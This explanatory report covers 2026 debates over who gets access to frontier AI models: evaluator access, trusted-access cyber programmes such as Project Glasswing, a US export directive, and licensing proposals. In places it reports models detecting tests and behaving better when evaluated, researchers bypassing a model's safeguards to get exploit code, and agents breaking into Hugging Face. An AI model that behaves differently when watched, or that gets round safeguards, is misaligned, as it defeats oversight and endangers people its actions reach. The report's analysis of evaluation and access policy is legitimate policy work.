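Reasoning traces can reveal problems when a model's answer alone looks fine. In the joint exercise on agents, testers found that recorded reasoning could show unsafe thinking even when the agent did no harm. But a trace is useful only if it reflects what the model is actually computing, and competitors could use it to train a copy of the model.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access because models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better than usual. With access to a model's internal activity, a tester can train a classifier to estimate whether the model is being honest, a method the UN panel also describes. The classifier may be wrong, but it gives the tester evidence other than the model's output.

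A tester with access to a developer's training data can check whether it contained the answers to a benchmark. Access to the developer's internal results lets a tester see whether the company published only its best runs.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model, and the complete model soon leaked onto BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Access through the ordinary interface also carries risks. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated requests to train its own models on OpenAI's outputs. Write access, which lets someone change the model, has the worst ratings in the matrix because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden instruction that affects every later user.

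These ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They do not estimate how likely an attack is. The study also leaves out open models and government testers, so it cannot show whether a state institute would be a safer host than a private evaluator. It mostly excludes misbehaviour by the model itself, which was the problem in the Hugging Face incident. A model that has tools and a network connection during an evaluation can harm people who never agreed to take part.

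Developers can reduce most of the risks without refusing access. A tester can examine weights inside a computing environment from which nothing can be copied. The developer can log each session and set passwords to expire when the evaluation ends. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need protection too. If they run a secret test on the developer's computers, the developer may see the questions and train the next model on them.

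### From access to evidence

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to a model's internal components and versions without safeguards. The code does not define "sufficient", and Hurel and colleagues found no agreed standard for the minimum an evaluator needs. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 also include external evaluation. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have now committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to ensure that the results are useful.

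An evaluator can have excellent access to a model and still learn little about it. In the joint hacking test, agents had ten attempts at each task. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten about one time in 18, so ten failures do not safely rule out an ability that would be useful to a patient attacker. Ruling out a 5% success rate with similar confidence takes nearly 60 attempts. If the test machine was faulty, even 60 failures would be weak evidence about the model.

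In another of the network's 2026 pieces, France's institute recommends that evaluators first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. Otherwise, a company can give testers access, receive a report of mixed findings and release the model on the planned date regardless. An evaluator could agree in advance with the developer or regulator that a given result would delay the release.

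Anyone who relies on the results needs to be able to examine them. METR could evaluate the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the October assessment, but a regulator in Brussels or Beijing could not and would have to decide whether to trust METR.

Full publication isn't always possible. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold test questions about weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Those details could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on the questions. Other governments would need this material to repeat the tests that matter most to them, so they would have to get it confidentially or accept the results unchecked.

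## The case for letting developers decide who gets access

When tests show that a model can break into computers, somebody has to decide who may use it. In 2026, the developer usually made that decision.

The idea is a few years older than the programmes that now apply it. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane named it "structured access" and proposed it as an alternative to publishing a model or keeping it private, the two options developers had tended to consider. People would use the model on systems the developer controls, so that the developer could permit some uses and block others. A year later Irene Solaiman described a "gradient" of release, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download and study, with hosted products and programming interfaces in between. The trusted-access programmes of 2026 put different users at different points on that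 gradient.

### Why the developer

The developer usually knows the model best. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of those comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Epoch AI published this two months after the announcement, but Anthropic had known from the start which version was which.

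Developers can also act faster than legislatures, few of which could amend a law in about six months. OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. By 10 August it had released three successive models for security work and reorganised the programme's tiers.

A company that runs the model can see how people use it, including attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests, and can cut off a user the same day.

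In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Defenders who get such a model first can use the head start to fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same argument, adding that some of the coming models will have open weights. An approval process that took a year would use up the whole head start.

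### How a trusted-access programme works

An applicant first has to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work. Since October the programme has had three tiers, with stricter requirements for riskier work. (Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

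| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
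| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

To get Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. OpenAI publishes looser criteria. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

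Next the company decides which model and which safeguards the applicant gets. Normally, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request and may block it, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of what gets through. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ by access level. Asked to write an exploit for a known flaw in web software, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or the system flagged the chat. For a trusted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, also built a tool for doing that.

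In August OpenAI renamed the tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the screening from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at specialised tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login:

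| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference here because the model still refused nearly everything. The test covers only advanced requests, though, so it provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

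After approval, an administrator usually has to assign the access to particular staff or projects. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse and have people review automated alerts. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Those who don't comply go back to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

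Both companies can suspend a member. OpenAI's *Подати запит на довірений доступ для кібербезпеки*, the Ukrainian version of its application form, lets the company end access at its "sole discretion" without a refund. Some penalties follow fixed rules. For example, an organisation that exceeds Anthropic's limit on users in its developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

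### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to an invited group of defenders rather than release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

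The partners were to use the model for defence and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The software's developers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

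By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its count of serious flaws in those projects shrinks at every stage:

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
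| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that Anthropic reported at the maintainers' request before anyone had checked them.)

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. This figure is early, since Anthropic was still well inside the 90 days that the industry normally allows before publishing a flaw, and it probably misses some unannounced fixes. But Anthropic admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Slow patching weakens the argument that a head start helps defenders, because any flaw still unpatched when attackers get a comparable model remains open to them.

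### How big the jump was

Anthropic justified the restriction by saying that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI used public evidence to test each claim separately.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score, much as its general capability index does, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had also found a clear advance, especially on simulated attacks with many steps.

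It was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in practice. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But $100 million would buy four trillion tokens of input at the launch price, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. A startup called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

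Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Epoch still thought the Mythos models would force everyone to patch much faster if they were widely available.

This distinction affects how much the restriction harmed the defenders whom Anthropic left out. An attacker needs a working exploit, whereas a defender can often fix a flaw without one. If most of the jump was in exploitation, excluded defenders lost less than the headlines suggested, because public models could already do much of the searching. Anthropic's customers had used one public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Excluded defenders still lost something, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. That proof saves time for the people who check reports, and their time was scarce in Glasswing.

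### The same model for the public

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place when classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival system, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

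Some users are affected far more than that average. If one session in forty concerned security and the classifiers caught every one, the overall rate would be only 2.5%, but security professionals would never get Fable's full ability in their own field. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn accepted that some legitimate security work would be routed away. Biologists fared worse, since at launch Fable passed most requests in biology and chemistry to Opus.

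The timing is awkward for the argument that Anthropic's judgement can be relied on. On 2 June the company wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards needed for a general release of such a model. A week later it called them robust enough. Both statements can be true, because the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Anthropic gave up some of the precision. It had also paid outsiders to attack the classifiers for a total of more than 1,000 hours, and they had found no universal way around them, though this leaves open whether such screening stops determined attackers. But Anthropic itself decided that this was enough, and it had a product to launch. The US government then used an export directive to take both models offline for a time.

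In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 in a form that returns only results. A company can have the model scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but it cannot ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because an attacker's best chance is to steer the model through direct conversation. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with security companies, which use its restricted models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer access.

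### Trusted access in biology

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other biological research, as a research preview in April 2026. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply for access, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A separate tier lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for biological work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* explains that applicants must describe their organisation and intended uses because the same abilities could help someone do harm.

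In June, Anthropic planned a narrower release that would give a small number of researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its hacking safeguards still on. Being able to remove only some safeguards is a strength of tiered access, since a vaccine researcher has no need for exploits.

### Picking winners

The most common complaint is that a private company now decides who can compete in computer security. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and rivals without access had to compete against them using a weaker model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described the programme at launch as limited to a few major technology companies.

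By April 2026, OpenAI had said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and more automation over time, and it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic chose its first partners itself, but it has since published detailed requirements for its tiers. It explained its June expansion by the damage an attack could do, estimating that for most of the roughly 150 new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

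Published criteria are an improvement because a firm can see which requirements it doesn't meet and work to meet them, but they still leave developers a lot of discretion. "Ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" is hardly an objective test, and meeting Anthropic's listed requirements does not guarantee approval. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Developers are attractive gatekeepers because they can act quickly, but that speed also lets them correct mistakes in ways that leave users to bear the consequences. OpenAI once removed an unstated number of individual members because of a fault in its own verification process, then apologised and invited them to reapply without promising to restore their access.

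### Small defenders and poor countries

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number.

The October tiers are much more open. An independent researcher with a paid plan can apply for Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models. OpenAI's individual members can normally apply only for Daybreak Blue, which does not reduce refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An organisation needs Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals on those models. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check and still get the same version of OpenAI's best model as the public. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders were already complaining of high refusal rates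 across frontier models.

Both companies reply that people can benefit from a model without using it. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software. A fix to the Linux kernel protects a small clinic as well as a bank, provided the clinic installs it. A hospital with no security researchers may benefit more from a product that supplies patches than from a model it doesn't know how to use. But these products come from security vendors that the developers have approved, so relying on them to help those without access makes the first complaint stronger.

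Shared fixes also help poor countries, except with software that only they use, such as a national tax system. The June expansion of Glasswing reached organisations in more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those given access. Anthropic says that most new members provide critical infrastructure to many other countries and that it intends to expand further abroad.

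An applicant's location can still count against it. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment as a ground for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access. Those concerns are sensible, but they affect every applicant in a country, including trustworthy hospitals and banks. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a special route for laboratories at American universities. Laboratories elsewhere would presumably have to qualify through an ordinary business agreement.

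### Commercial motives

Axios called selective access the best of both worlds for the two companies, because they could keep frightening abilities away from criminals and still earn money from those abilities as they considered selling shares to the public. Restricting access can also advertise a model by suggesting that it is too powerful for ordinary customers. Fable's block on copying may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

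Some evidence suggests that developers do not restrict access for purely commercial reasons. Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so it did not use the restriction to charge a premium. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase can guarantee a place in Daybreak. It also says it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British testing institutes so that they could examine the model's abilities and safeguards. A company interested only in sales would be unlikely to withhold its best product from most of its customers for two months. Still, developers have a financial incentive to admit too many people, because they lose revenue when they admit too few, and others bear much of the damage when they admit the wrong person.

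Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for large projects like Glasswing. The October programme has no such body. Anthropic itself decides who gets access to the lower two tiers, and it reviews every new applicant for the highest tier with the US government.

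## The case for government licensing and approval of access

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, but misuse of a frontier model can harm people who may never have dealt with Anthropic, such as a patient whose hospital goes offline. Supporters of licensing argue that an authority accountable to the public should decide who gets the model, because the public bears the risks to national security. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but they have little power over a company's decision to release a product.

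Even a careful developer's interests can differ from the public's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn a company $1 billion and carry a 1% chance of an attack that costs society $500 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion. If the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, because it can't afford more or because nobody can prove which model the attacker used, its expected cost is $0.5 billion and the release looks profitable. For society, the release is worthwhile only if other people gain more than $4 billion from it.

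But officials have their own bias, toward refusing or delaying access. People blame them for an attack that follows an approval, but rarely for a flaw that a defender missed because the model arrived late.

Governments also have information that companies lack, because agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) can test a model on classified networks. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Senator Warner quoted a general as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. The NSA has made no official statement about this, so the claim remains second-hand. Warner used it to argue for faster testing before release. If it is true, no developer could have found this out alone.

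The best-known licensing proposal is *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in 2023 by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly. All three make it risky to wait for harm and then sue. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could anticipate new developments, and some means of enforcement. The strongest means it discussed was requiring developers to get a licence, as in aviation or banking, before deploying a frontier model and perhaps before training one. It also warned that licensing could entrench large companies.

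OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before Congress the same year and expected it to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) notes that Congress has not done so. When the US government decided in 2026 that some models were too dangerous to release freely, it had no licensing law to use.

### The order of 2 June

The first plan was for voluntary testing. In May the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A draft executive order from that month, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its wider release. Trump called off the signing. The order he signed on 2 June cut the limit to 30 days, reportedly because of lobbying, according to Chatham House.

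Under the text the White House published, the director of the NSA uses the classified benchmarks to decide which models are "covered". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would qualify, give the government access to it, and then work with the government to select "trusted partners" for early access. The government's 30-day review comes before these selected defenders get the model. A full review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the lead that Anthropic expected to have over its rivals.

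The order creates no mandatory licence, and nobody can use it to sue the government. It directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers would have given few of these operators access at launch, which is one of the better practical arguments for giving a government a say in who gets access.

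### The directive of 12 June

After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June the company received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

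Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do this without issuing a public rule, by notifying a single company in a confidential "is informed" letter that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company in Texas releases controlled technology to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the technology has not left the country.

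Licensing access under export controls works only if using a model counts as receiving its technology, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers doubtful. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has relied on for this view. A bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

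Commerce's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that access does slowly leak technology. But the deemed-export rules exempt compiled programs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them.

The directive also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence but no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the directive had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

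Even if the legal authority for a nationality rule were clear, an online service would struggle to apply it. A provider may know a user's email address, payment details and internet address. The internet address suggests where the user is, but the rule depends on citizenship and permanent residence. An American in Berlin could use Fable, while a German on a work visa in Boston could not, unless she had a green card. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, and the provider may not know who they are. The provider could demand passports, but Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and a check caught 99% of those, a million would still get through.

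Nationality is a poor guide to danger. The directive covered British government testers, who had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, but not American criminals.

By Anthropic's account, the evidence behind the directive was thin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised a concern and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Both accounts may be true. With no agreed way to grade such a finding, officials and the company could look at the same report and disagree about whether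 it mattered.

Anthropic has since started drafting a grading scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would presumably score near the bottom on the first criterion, since older models could do the same things.

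### Approval by list

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented, exempting Mythos 5 for the organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions would get access. Fable 5 stayed offline. A provider can apply a list of organisations much more easily than a nationality rule, because it already knows which organisation holds each account. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

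The same day, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). At the government's request, it limited them at first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. There were 20, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI objected to this kind of process as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. Although the government had not ordered OpenAI to comply, it had taken a rival's best models off the market two weeks earlier, and OpenAI would have had that in mind. The wider release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

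Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and the company restored access the next day. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. In effect, this was a conditional licence that the two sides had negotiated privately while the models were offline.

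Supporters of licensing can claim some success here. Government pressure produced stronger safeguards within three weeks, CAISI tested them, and Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier mainly blocked something attackers could already do with other models.

### The unpublished framework and later releases

On 4 August the administration showed companies the voluntary framework that the June order required. It still had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings.

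According to those people, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that during the 30-day review, a developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from across the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly finished versions.

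For later releases, developers still gave the government early access but did not follow the rest of the June procedure. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government 3.5 Flash Cyber before release, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra. He told Axios that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

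Astra also had a staged release. It went first to members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This looks like the GPT-5.6 preview, which was restricted in June at the government's request, but OpenAI gave its own reasons for staging Astra's release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra was the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking, and that it had delayed parts of the release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI also decided who would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

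Nobody outside the process can say how consistently the government applies the 30-day review.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

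1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

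None of these layers gives the government a role, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does improve on the June order by covering training as well as release, and its text says that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies taking responsibility for safety.

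### Proposals for a licensing law

Amodei was already arguing for binding rules before the directive. In a June essay, he wrote that Trump's order should go further and require tests for the dangers of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic published a framework with the essay that would let the government block risky models, according to The Decoder. Developers would issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days. They would also hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

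Anthropic repeated its support for a power to block unsafe releases on the day the government used such a power against it. It objected to the procedure, which it said should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed legislation that would apply earlier in development. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would be more than half of METR's latest doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can complete.

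OpenAI published its own proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it described the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depended. Any licensing law would also have to specify these. An agency needs a test that can distinguish models it should approve from models it should refuse, but developers' own tests increasingly give ambiguous results.

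### Europe and China

In the European Union, a company can release a frontier model without asking permission, but it must meet the AI Act's duties. The AI Office may bring in outside experts when it evaluates a model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* identifies the legal basis as the main difference from the American order. Both give a government access to models, but the EU does so under a published statute, while the United States uses a threshold that outsiders cannot see.

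OpenAI reported the July break-in at Hugging Face by its agents to both the AI Office and the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The American framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026). The weakness of the European route is that an attacker may have used a model for weeks before the AI Office has it withdrawn.

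China comes closer to requiring a licence. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers any popular chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services, which included 302 by the end of 2024. The assessment deals mostly with content, such as political speech, discrimination and false information. It was not designed to test whether a model can hack a power station's computer systems. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

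| | Before release | After release | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No power under the June order, but Commerce has used export controls | Threshold classified, framework unpublished |
| European Union | Notification and safety duties, no approval | AI Office can investigate, require changes or order withdrawal | Published |
| China | Assessment and registration of public services | Regulators can suspend a service | Largely published, mostly about content |

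China's system shows that a government can register hundreds of AI services without stopping the industry. It provides little evidence about licensing dangerous capabilities, because its assessment does not measure them.

### Objections and replies

The American government took four positions within a month: voluntary testing, a ban on access by foreigners, a list of approved organisations and then no restriction. Chatham House called this volatile and bad for both security and investors. A company planning a release, or a bank building its defences around a model, cannot rely on access that one official may withdraw at any time. Supporters of licensing can reply that the events of June show what happens without a licensing law. A statute could set deadlines, require the government to give reasons and allow an appeal, none of which Anthropic had when it received the directive.

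The case for secrecy is stronger than usually presented, because developers who knew exactly how the NSA tests for hacking could train a model to fall just short of the threshold. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure, the time limits and the definition of a covered model. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying only that being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

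Allied defenders were among the first to lose out. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, and the directive took it away days later. The organisations approved on 26 June were all American. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied governments and their AI institutes also weakens the shared evidence that everyone would need in a crisis. A licensing authority could approve allied institutions too, so this objection applies more to how Washington used its power than to licensing itself. However, a national authority answers to its own voters and has little reason to put a foreign hospital ahead of any domestic concern.

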